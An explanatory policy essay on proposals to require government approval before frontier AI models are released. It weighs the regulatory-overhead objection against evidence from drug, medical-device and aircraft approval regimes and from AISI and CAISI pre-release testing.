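# Regulatory overhead as an objection to pre-deployment approval of frontier AI

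## What approval before release means, and the case that it costs too much

Pre-deployment approval of frontier AI is a proposed rule under which a company may not release its most capable models until a public authority permits it. The proposal has circulated in Washington since 2023 and returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the idea. His *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) traces the administration's sudden interest in vetting partly to Anthropic's announcement. The main objection is to overhead, meaning everything a regime costs beyond what the developer would have spent anyway. Opponents hold that overhead slows American companies and so weakens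 national security. Supporters answer that it pays for safety testing, and that a dangerous release also harms national security.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones of its day, or more so. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limited the term to highly capable general models that could do severe harm, for instance by helping a non-expert build a biological weapon. The paper acknowledged that this definition was too loose for a statute, since a regulator would have to judge a model's danger before knowing whether the rule applied. Drafters therefore look for measurable criteria. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research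 and development.

### Five regimes, from mild to strict

The proposals can be ranked by how much the government can compel. The mildest is voluntary testing, in which a developer lets government evaluators test an unreleased model but remains free to ignore their findings. Anthropic already submits its systems before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and to its British counterpart. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 extends the practice. It asks developers to share certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A Hoover Institution paper adds that the order forbids interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

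A notification rule only requires developers to tell the government what they are doing, and they can then carry on without approval. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked this way for the largest models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes the order's reporting requirements for next-generation models and computing clusters.

In its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory access to frontier models without a veto over their release. In a provision-by-provision commentary of the same name, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology explains that CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop the release, and that the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline (Khan, 2026).

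Under approval before release, the government makes the final decision on whether a model can be released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. He wants a qualified third party to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks.

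Anthropic's framework describes a veto more than a permit. The agency could block a release if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the developer could release the model. In one variant, the agency would have to sue first. If the agency is slow, a developer that needs a permit has to wait, but under a veto or a deadline the model is released and the public goes without the review. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up.

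Under the strictest regime, licensing of development, a developer needs permission even to train a model. Smith sketches how this might work for OpenAI and its then partner Microsoft. Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would get one to train a model in them, then apply again before offering the finished model to customers.

A regulator can also license a company instead of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier statutes in general should cover large developers rather than particular models. If a regulator examined a company's practices once a year, the company would not have to wait for approval at every release, but the regulator would know less about any one model.

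### Why a release gate and a development license differ

While officials decide whether to approve a model for release, the developer can keep training it, let its own staff use it, and start work on its successor. If the worry is public misuse, release is the right point to require approval.

Some dangers arise before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before then, and that developers already use models internally or have paid testers try them. Developers may never sell some models, preferring to use them to produce something else. Smith gives the example of a poorly secured computing cluster that trains a frontier system, which a rival country then steals. Requiring approval only for release would not address these dangers, but a development license could, because the regulator can refuse to let a training run begin or can require security against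 theft and a risk assessment first. Smith also mentions a compromise in which only release needs a license, but the developer must show that it trained the model safely to get one. That gives companies a reason to train safely, though the regulator finds out only afterward whether they did.

A release gate and a development license also cause different kinds of delay. If a gate holds every model for ten days, the public gets each model ten days later than it otherwise would, but the lag need not grow, because the developer can train the next model during the review. If a license instead adds ten days before each training run, and the runs follow one another, the developer is sixty days behind after six generations. The objection that developers would fall behind foreign rivals is therefore much stronger against a development license than against a release gate, and critics of "licensing"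 do not always say which one they mean.

### The 2023 proposals

The idea reached Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold. That wording covers both approval before release and a license to develop.

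"Frontier AI Regulation" followed in July. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It described a progression from self-regulation, to an authority that can fine and publicly name offenders, to licenses. It reserved licenses for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and less restrictive methods look inadequate. It said that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

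They acknowledged other drawbacks too. Early rules might become hard to change, and compliance could burden safety research, worsening the problem the rules were meant to solve. Incumbents might gain power, industry might capture regulators who lacked expertise, and companies might move abroad. They also expected any cost imposed on developers of a new technology to slow innovation, all else equal. They tentatively judged that narrow rules could still support useful innovation, partly because public harm and the backlash to it also slow innovation.

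The two companies have since moved in opposite directions. In May 2025 Altman asked senators to keep doing what had worked, in testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint stops short of a veto. By Amodei's account, Anthropic feared in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it backed transparency laws first. It supported powers to block releases only after Mythos had made the danger concrete.

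### The objection

In the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump put American leadership in AI down partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another Washington think tank, had given the fullest version of the argument a month earlier. With the steps laid out, it runs:

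1. Approval before release adds delay, compliance cost, uncertainty and barriers to entry.
2. These slow American developers.
3. Slower American developers weaken national security, because foreign rivals do not wait.
4. So approval before release weakens national security.

Delay is the most obvious of the four burdens. Castro observes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers build models in months, while federal reviews of other products can take years. Delay also hinders safety work. Altman told the Senate that learning from real use was vital for making AI systems safer, and developers cannot learn this way while a model awaits approval.

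Compliance cost is the cost of the staff, documents, auditors and secure access that a review requires. Every developer covered by the rule would pay it, including those whose models turn out to be harmless.

Uncertainty hurts companies even when the average wait is short, because they cannot plan around a standard they have not seen. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary June program had become licensing in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass. The government still had not published its framework in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. Castro also worries about politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department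 of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

One objection to pre-deployment approval is that it makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs that would stop a startup, and that economists were therefore less surprised than most when Altman asked for licenses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would also be accused of seeking this advantage. Anthropic's proposed thresholds partly address the objection, since they would exempt a company with modest revenue and a research budget under $1 billion. But Khan calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup crosses into the frontier tier. A revenue threshold only delays that burden until the company grows,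 and it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that approval harms security in one respect. To conclude that it harms security on balance, the argument also needs the premise that the review does not prevent a greater harm, which both critics add. Castro expects foreign open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run them and nobody can recall them) to give attackers similar abilities whatever the US government does. Lyons doubts that reviewers could certify a model as safe in the first place. A drug has fixed chemistry and bounded risks, whereas a language model receives a nearly endless variety of inputs, and its own developers cannot predict all its failures.

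### The reply

Defenders of approval accept premise 1. Amodei concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to choose well. Defenders dispute how much the overhead slows anyone and, above all, the missing premise. A model that can break into banks or power grids is itself a security problem once it is on sale, because adversaries can buy it too.

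Supporters of mandatory review argue from incentives. A developer that holds a model back for a week bears the cost of the delay. If the model later helps someone shut down a hospital network, the patients and the hospital bear most of the loss. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore test less than the public would want, and probably even less when a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic's framework concludes that "self-assessment is not enough."

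Lyons rejects this account of how developers behave. No law made Anthropic test Mythos or withhold it. The company found the problem itself and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defenses. Lyons believes that reputation, commercial interest and the threat of lawsuits prompted this caution and will do so again. In a second example, Altman testified that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

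These examples are real and lend the objection some support, because a review adds little besides overhead where a developer would have tested well anyway. But they show careful behavior by two leading companies, one of which was then asking for regulation. A rule has to work for the least careful developer at the frontier, and Mythos doesn't show how that developer would behave. Lyons's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If nobody can test a model well enough to learn whether it is dangerous, Anthropic could not have done so with Mythos. Since it did, outside testers can presumably find some dangers too, and Lyons accepts that certification would reduce some risks.

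The camps are closer on testing than the argument suggests. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, but opposes letting the government block their release.

### When a review pays for itself

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Only the part of a review that outlasts the developer's own testing moves the release date, so the expected added delay in days is

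*added delay* = max(0, *R* − *T*) + *p* × *F*

where *R* is the length of the review, *T* is the in-house testing that can run alongside it, *p* is the chance that reviewers demand fixes, and *F* is the time those fixes take. The review is worth having if

*d* × *L* > *V* × *added delay* + *C*

where *d* is the cut in the probability of disaster, *L* the loss if disaster comes, *V* the value of a day's earlier release, and *C* the cost of compliance.

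In an invented example, a 30-day review overlaps with 20 days of in-house testing and reviewers demand no fixes, so the release slips by 10 days. Each day of delay costs $50 million and compliance costs $20 million, for a total of $520 million. The disaster that the review is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. To justify its cost, the review must lower the probability of that disaster by at least 0.52 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 190. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

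| Change to the invented example | Added delay | Total cost | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | $520 million | 0.52 points |
| Review runs entirely alongside in-house testing | 0 days | $20 million | 0.02 points |
| No overlap at all | 30 days | $1.52 billion | 1.52 points |
| One chance in five of fixes that take 30 days | 16 days | $820 million | 0.82 points |
| Release day worth $10 million | 10 days | $120 million | 0.12 points |
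| Release day worth $200 million | 10 days | $2.02 billion | 2.02 points |
| Compliance costs $40 million | 10 days | $540 million | 0.54 points |
| Disaster costs $10 billion | 10 days | $520 million | 5.2 points |
| Disaster costs $1 trillion | 10 days | $520 million | 0.052 points |

How much the review overlaps with the developer's own testing matters a great deal, and a law can influence it. A 30-day review would fit entirely within a testing period as long as GPT-4's, provided the reviewers got a version close enough to the final one for their findings to hold. Doubling the compliance bill hardly matters for a very large company. For a startup whose release is worth $100,000 a day, the same ten-day delay costs $1 million, but the same paperwork still costs $20 million, which creates a barrier to entry.

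The time spent on a repair that reviewers demand is a pure loss only if the model didn't need the repair. If it did, making the repair is the purpose of the review, and the benefit counts on the other side of the inequality.

A review also cannot remove more risk than the developer's own testing left behind. If the chance of disaster after that testing was only 0.3 percent, even perfect reviewers could not justify the $520 million. If reviewers catch half of what would have gone wrong, that chance has to be at least 1.04 percent to justify the expense.

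Because the formula uses averages, it omits the harm to a company of not knowing when it may launch. It also omits the startups that never form. The value of a release day is hard to estimate too. Some of the revenue is only postponed or goes to another American company, so the country loses less than the developer does. But users gain more from a good model than they pay for it, and the figure should also include the national security value of a day's lead over a foreign rival. Still, a developer can estimate its revenue, and once a regime has run for a year or two, anyone with access to its records can work out the delays, the compliance costs and how often reviewers demand changes.

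No such record will settle *d* or *L*. Khan notes that the field has no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's cyber and biological capabilities, so nobody can say with much confidence how far a review lowers the odds of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The size of that catastrophe is a guess across several orders of magnitude, and the value of the review depends on the product of the two guesses. Someone who expects the review to cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, against a loss of $100 billion, should pay up to $100 million for it, while someone who expects a cut of a full point, against a loss of $1 trillion, should pay up to $10 billion. The $520 million in the example lies between these amounts, so the two people would disagree about the review even if they agreed on how much delay and expense it would cause.

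## What drug, device and aircraft approval cost

Nobody has run an approval regime for frontier AI long enough to measure it, so both sides cite older ones. Castro points to aircraft. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared AI vetting with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. These regimes have decades of records, and economists have estimated several of the quantities for which the worked example above used made-up values.

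### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which it may not begin without the agency's clearance. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. If the results hold up, the company submits a new drug application, a huge file of trial and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that after approval the agency can still require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

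The FDA's own review takes up a fairly short part of this time. Under the deadlines in Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, the agency should act on a novel drug within 12 months of receiving the application, or within 8 for priority review. Actual times are close to these deadlines. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for the novel drugs approved in 2024, and Silverman (2026) reports in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* that the 2025 medians also matched the deadlines. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 and met its goals 96 percent of the time, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

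Preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 show that the agency approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones filed the year before in the first round of review. These figures put *p*, the chance that reviewers demand more, at roughly a quarter to a third. A company that resubmits with significant new data can expect to wait another six months, on top of the time it needs to gather the data.

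Trials take much longer than the review. In *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, Rising and Moscovitch (2015) looked at 27 medical devices that went through priority review between 2006 and 2013. The pivotal trials, the main ones on which approval rests, took a median of three years, ranging from three months to about seven years. Carpenter and Ezell argue that in approval regimes generally, most of the cost comes from the required experiments and little from the agency's decision. The FDA is also involved well before a company applies for approval. In 2025 its drug center received over 3,000 applications to begin human trials, about 12,300 trial protocols and more than 4,500 meeting requests, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*.

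How much of those years counts as overhead depends on how much a company would have tested anyway. It would surely run some trials, since doctors want evidence. Carpenter and Ezell expect it would run fewer, because the regulator sets a higher standard for launch than the company would set for itself. But nobody can observe which trials companies would run without the FDA, so there is no precise figure for the overhead of drug approval.

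### How an aircraft gets certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works alongside the manufacturer for most of an aircraft's development. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

1. The manufacturer briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for approval of the design (a type certificate) and of the factory (a production certificate).
2. The FAA fixes the set of rules that the design must meet, with special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover.
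3. The manufacturer proposes, rule by rule, which tests, analyses or inspections will show compliance, and the FAA agrees to the plan and a schedule.
4. FAA staff audit the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer tests prototypes on the ground and in the air and corrects what fails, while the FAA inspects them and oversees the flights.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.
7. After a last check of the production line, it issues the production certificate.

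Castro wrote that safety reviews of new aircraft take the FAA five to nine years. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, a page last updated in April 2020, confirms that range for a new type of aircraft and gives three to five years for an amended version of an existing type. Federal rules are consistent with this. According to a copy on CustomsMobile, an application to certify a large transport aircraft lapses after five years unless the manufacturer shows when applying that it needs longer.

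But "safety reviews" is a misleading name for those nine years. They begin when the manufacturer applies and include the time it spends finishing the design, building prototypes and flying them, most of which it would do without any regulator. The nine years therefore include a great deal of *T*, the developer's own testing. The FAA doesn't publish how much certification delays an airliner's entry into service. Castro's figure shows that aircraft take a long time to develop under supervision, but it isn't an estimate of the delay that supervision adds.

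The Boeing 737 MAX shows that much also depends on what the regulator treats as new. Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, with the FAA handling the aircraft as an amendment of the previous 737. FAA pilots and engineers flight-tested its controls, including MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. Two MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS did so on false sensor readings, and 346 people died. Certification had not caught the fault. The FAA described the changes from the previous model as "minor" on a 2020 web page, but as "major" in a newer version of the page.

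The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers do part of the aircraft certification work on its behalf, a practice that goes back to the 1920s. The agency defends this partly by arguing that other countries have similar programs, so American companies would be at a disadvantage to foreign competitors without delegation.

### The 1962 drug law

The classic attempt to estimate the cost of approval concerns the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company sent the FDA evidence that its drug was safe and could sell it after sixty days unless the agency objected. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly let a company go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline.

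Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, discredited this system, although it had in a sense worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. But doctors could still hand it out as an experimental drug, and *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) recounts that about 20,000 Americans received it. Ten American babies had deformities as a result. The 1962 law required FDA permission before human trials and well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked. The paperwork grew greatly. One manufacturer, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic ten years later.

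The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe that thalidomide would have passed under the 1962 law as well.

The Chicago school economist Sam Peltzman published his estimate of the law's effects in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound had not been on the market before. American companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, and an average of 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he fitted a model to the years before it that predicted new drugs from growth in demand for drugs. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a text by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 a year after 1962. By this estimate, the law prevented about 25 new drugs a year, or 60 percent.

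Fewer drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman also tried to measure waste. If doctors had been prescribing ineffective drugs because they believed false advertising, they should have bought less of a new drug as they learned better. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, both before and after the law. He concluded that ineffective drugs had cost patients little. His annual balance, in dollars of the time, was:

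| Effect of the 1962 law | Gain or loss to consumers per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less competition, so higher prices | −$50 million |
| Net | −$250 million to −$350 million |

These figures leave out safety, which Peltzman assessed separately by weighing an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide against delays to major cures. He concluded, much more tentatively, that the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor delayed any extraordinary treatment, but that its procedures went too far in avoiding risk.

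The FDA and its allies in the Senate attacked the study at hearings in 1973. They said the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model already allowed for. Their better argument was that he had counted trivial drugs along with important ones. By the FDA's own classification, the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about level for 22 years, so the law had mostly cut trivial ones. Peltzman later replied that the classification was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected to using sales as a measure of worth, since doctors often prescribe drugs that experts think they should rarely use. This is a serious problem for the waste estimate, because if doctors never learn that a drug doesn't work, demand for it won't fall, and Peltzman's test will find no waste.

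A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effects from those of the thalidomide scandal that led to it. The scandal would have made companies, doctors and FDA staff more cautious even without the law.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, soon strengthened Peltzman's side with a different kind of evidence. He compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and found that America lagged well behind and that Britain had gained more from the additional drugs than it lost through side effects. The FDA had told the Senate that Americans were missing nothing important, but the head of its drug bureau retracted that in 1974. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which FDA staff attributed largely to one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs.

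The 1962 law very probably reduced the number of new drugs, and some of the missing drugs were valuable. The 60 percent figure is much less certain, and the dollar figures assume that doctors' purchases reflect the drugs' value. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, examined newer cases and concluded that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits." Mulligan also points out that patients who wait for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved and possibly unsafe ones, a harm that studies of the FDA tend to omit. Castro's warning about foreign open-weight models is a similar argument.

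### Medical devices

Devices offer cleaner evidence, because the FDA regulates different types differently and sometimes changes how it regulates a type. It sorts devices into three classes. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies. By the companies' own estimates, FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II, with a ten-month delay for Class II.

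To study the effects of lighter device regulation, Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not move. The study used patents, FDA filings, insurance claims and injury reports, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the change.

| | From Class III to II | From Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by 140 percent or more | Up 62 percent, but not clearly so against the preferred comparison group |
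| Companies new to the FDA process | Up 600 percent, from a base of 0.1 a year | Up 72 percent |
| Prices of outpatient procedures using the device | No figure | Down 32 percent |
| Serious injuries and deaths reported | No significant change | Significant fall |

The percentages in the middle column are large partly because the base was small. A 600 percent rise from 0.1 means that a device type went from one newcomer every ten years to seven. Also, the FDA moved only 12 device types from Class III to II on its own initiative. But the gains appear against all three of Rogers's comparison groups, and small companies with little regulatory experience account for the largest increases in innovation, which is good evidence for the barrier-to-entry part of the overhead objection.

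The fall in injuries is harder to explain, but Rogers attributes it to the threat of lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defense in court. They lost it when a device type dropped to Class I, which gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. The improvement came mainly from large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, and safety did not change in a later round of deregulation, when the legal defense was already gone. A law that gave licensed AI developers similar protection from lawsuits could therefore make them less careful.

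The FDA chose well-established device types with relatively good safety records for lighter review, so these results don't show that regulators can safely skip the review of a new kind of product. Rogers warns that lighter review can raise risk while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, and frontier models are roughly at that stage now. The results fit a regime that starts strict and relaxes as evidence builds. They also suggest that such a regime will relax late, since the FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses down a class.

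In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval than later entrants. That implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that the extra wait cost upwards of 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers.

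Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the delay, and that reviews went faster after the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes an earlier version of the study, in which the FDA issued such guidance for nine devices and later applicants got through review about 40 percent faster, or 6.1 months sooner. If AI is similar, much of the overhead comes from the problem Dean Ball complained about, that nobody knew how to pass the government's 2026 review. Officials could then remove that part of the overhead without testing any less.

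Europe has traditionally required less testing of medical devices before sale than the United States, so the two systems can be compared. Testing raises the cost of entry and delays sales, but it also helps buyers learn which products work. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. Europe has since tightened its rules. Until 2026, the claim that this discouraged innovation rested mostly on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, which describes a new economic model of the effect. In that model, three extra years of patent protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 percent.

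### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. The agency used the money to hire staff and committed to deadlines. The FDA credits this program with a significant reduction in review times, and the agency's recent punctuality is consistent with that. But when Congress set up a similar program for devices, review times fell more slowly than before, and Sun and Ferguson, in a working paper for the Mercatus Center, concluded that the program did not appear to have achieved its purpose.

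It is less clear whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The FDA says it kept its "rigorous standards," but it is judging a program that pays its staff. The first-round results are somewhat reassuring, since reviewers under a deadline still turned back a quarter to a third of applications. Under the sixty-day rule of 1938, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA didn't decide in time, but the modern deadline only obliges the FDA to decide.

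What happens after approval is a greater concern. The FDA now approves many drugs on early indicators, such as a shrinking tumor, without waiting to see whether patients live longer, and relies on companies to finish the research later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI regime that approved models quickly on condition of later testing would need a way to make developers do that testing.

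### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto informed by the results. This gives companies a reason to run good tests. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on getting later drugs approved. A frontier developer would have the same incentive, probably a stronger one.

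For drug-style approval to work, a regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous. The regulator also needs to see who is developing what. This is fairly feasible for AI because few companies can afford to develop a frontier model, and the computing clusters that train one are hard to hide. Cheaper training would make this oversight harder.

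Measuring the risk is a bigger difficulty. Doctors know how to look for liver damage and can estimate its frequency from thousands of patients, but there is no such sample of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. (The next section covers how well current tests of AI models work.) They also worry about enforcement. A drug that fails its trials does no harm on the shelf, but a thief can use an unreleased model, and a laboratory abroad can develop one outside the regulator's reach.

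They conclude that the conditions for an effective regime may not exist yet, though this could change. The FDA itself began with much less power. Under a 1906 law, the government could act against most drugs only once they were on sale, and review before sale came in the 1930s. Lawmakers could likewise begin with reporting rules for AI and learn from them. The authors admit that the worst disaster might happen before lawmakers have learned what they need to. Their history slightly eases the fear that strict rules drive business abroad, since Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States but eventually moved toward the American standard.

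Castro rejects the comparison. Drugs act physically on the body, while he sees AI models as information products, closer to software, publishing or speech. The United States lets publishers publish without permission and holds them liable afterward for fraud, defamation or incitement. He mentions one exception, that former national security officials must submit their books for review, and complains of the disputes and delays this has caused. But that exception weakens his case. The government reviews those books in advance because nobody can take back a published secret, and the argument for reviewing a model that can break into power grids is much the same. Calling something software also doesn't settle how to regulate it, since the FAA had to certify MCAS, which was software, because it could crash an airplane.

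The best-known argument for regulating products before they are sold comes from medicine. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman who wrote several drug laws, argued that acting against misleading claims once a product is on the market cannot protect consumers. He was writing about ineffective and unsafe remedies, whose victims had at least chosen to take them.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues against Castro that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with AI. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and the safety regulator mostly tests and orders recalls afterward. Nuclear power is a better one, because a reactor needs a license and an accident harms people who had no say in it.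 Sexton concedes Castro's point that agencies like the FDA are slow. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), which also opposes vetting, calls the FDA's methods deeply flawed and wrong for AI, but prefers their predictability and technical grounds to ad hoc decisions by the White House.

Comparing frontier AI with drugs, devices and aircraft is more useful when it focuses on the features that affect whether a review is worthwhile. Supporters and opponents of pre-deployment approval instead pick the similarities that suit their case.

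| | New drug | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial life | Many years | Decades | Often months before a better model arrives |
| Change after approval | Molecule stays the same | Slow, and major changes need certification | Frequent, by developer and customers |
| What testers can measure | Known harms in large samples | Compliance with detailed rules | Some dangerous abilities, but not the odds of catastrophe |
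| Withdrawal | Regulator can end sales | Regulator can ground the fleet | Easy if the developer hosts it, impossible if the weights are public |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly the patient | Mostly passengers and crew | Often people who never used it |

The overhead objection is strongest when it concerns the short commercial life of AI models. In the earlier version of Stern's study, a delay of about seven months used up 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. If a frontier model leads its rivals for six months, the same share of its lead is only 29 to 38 days. A month's added delay would therefore hurt an AI developer about as much, proportionally, as the seven-month delay hurts a pioneering device maker, and a review as long as the FDA's would outlast the product. Any workable review of AI models has to finish in weeks, so it can't include anything like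 a three-year trial.

The case for approval in advance is also weaker when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off or restrict it the same day if testers missed something. This does not undo damage already done, and it is not possible with open-weight models.

Harm to third parties strengthens the case for requiring approval. Wardell thought that doctors should weigh the risks of a drug for each patient, which is reasonable when the patient takes both the risk and the benefit. But a hospital does not choose the risk that a criminal will use an AI model to disable its network. Peltzman's method would not count this harm, because it values a product by what buyers will pay for it, and the criminal is one of the buyers. Lawsuits are also an unreliable substitute for approval. Rogers found that they did least to improve safety at small companies,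 which can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy. All but the richest AI developers could do the same after a disaster that cost $100 billion.

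## What testing before release finds, and what it takes

Two government bodies already test frontier models before release, and their results are the best available evidence on how much a review could lower the chance of a disaster. CAISI, in the United States, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus more toward national security in 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI), in Britain, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and neither body can block a release.

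CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Its task force looks for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies. AISI's work is easier to judge than CAISI's because AISI regularly publishes what it finds.

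### What testers get and what they measure

Developers usually sell models behind classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. AISI can switch these off. AISI's *Incident Report*, about an accident in the institute's own testing, explains that testing without classifiers is the best way to measure a model's full capabilities. The results therefore describe a worst case, and a customer would find the same model harder to misuse.

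AISI's hardest tests of hacking ability use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Testers give an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) a goal, such as finding a protected file, and see how far it gets. In May 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had launched Mythos only a month earlier (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A permit based on tests of the first version would have covered a noticeably weaker model than the new one.

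A reviewer with a small budget may also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

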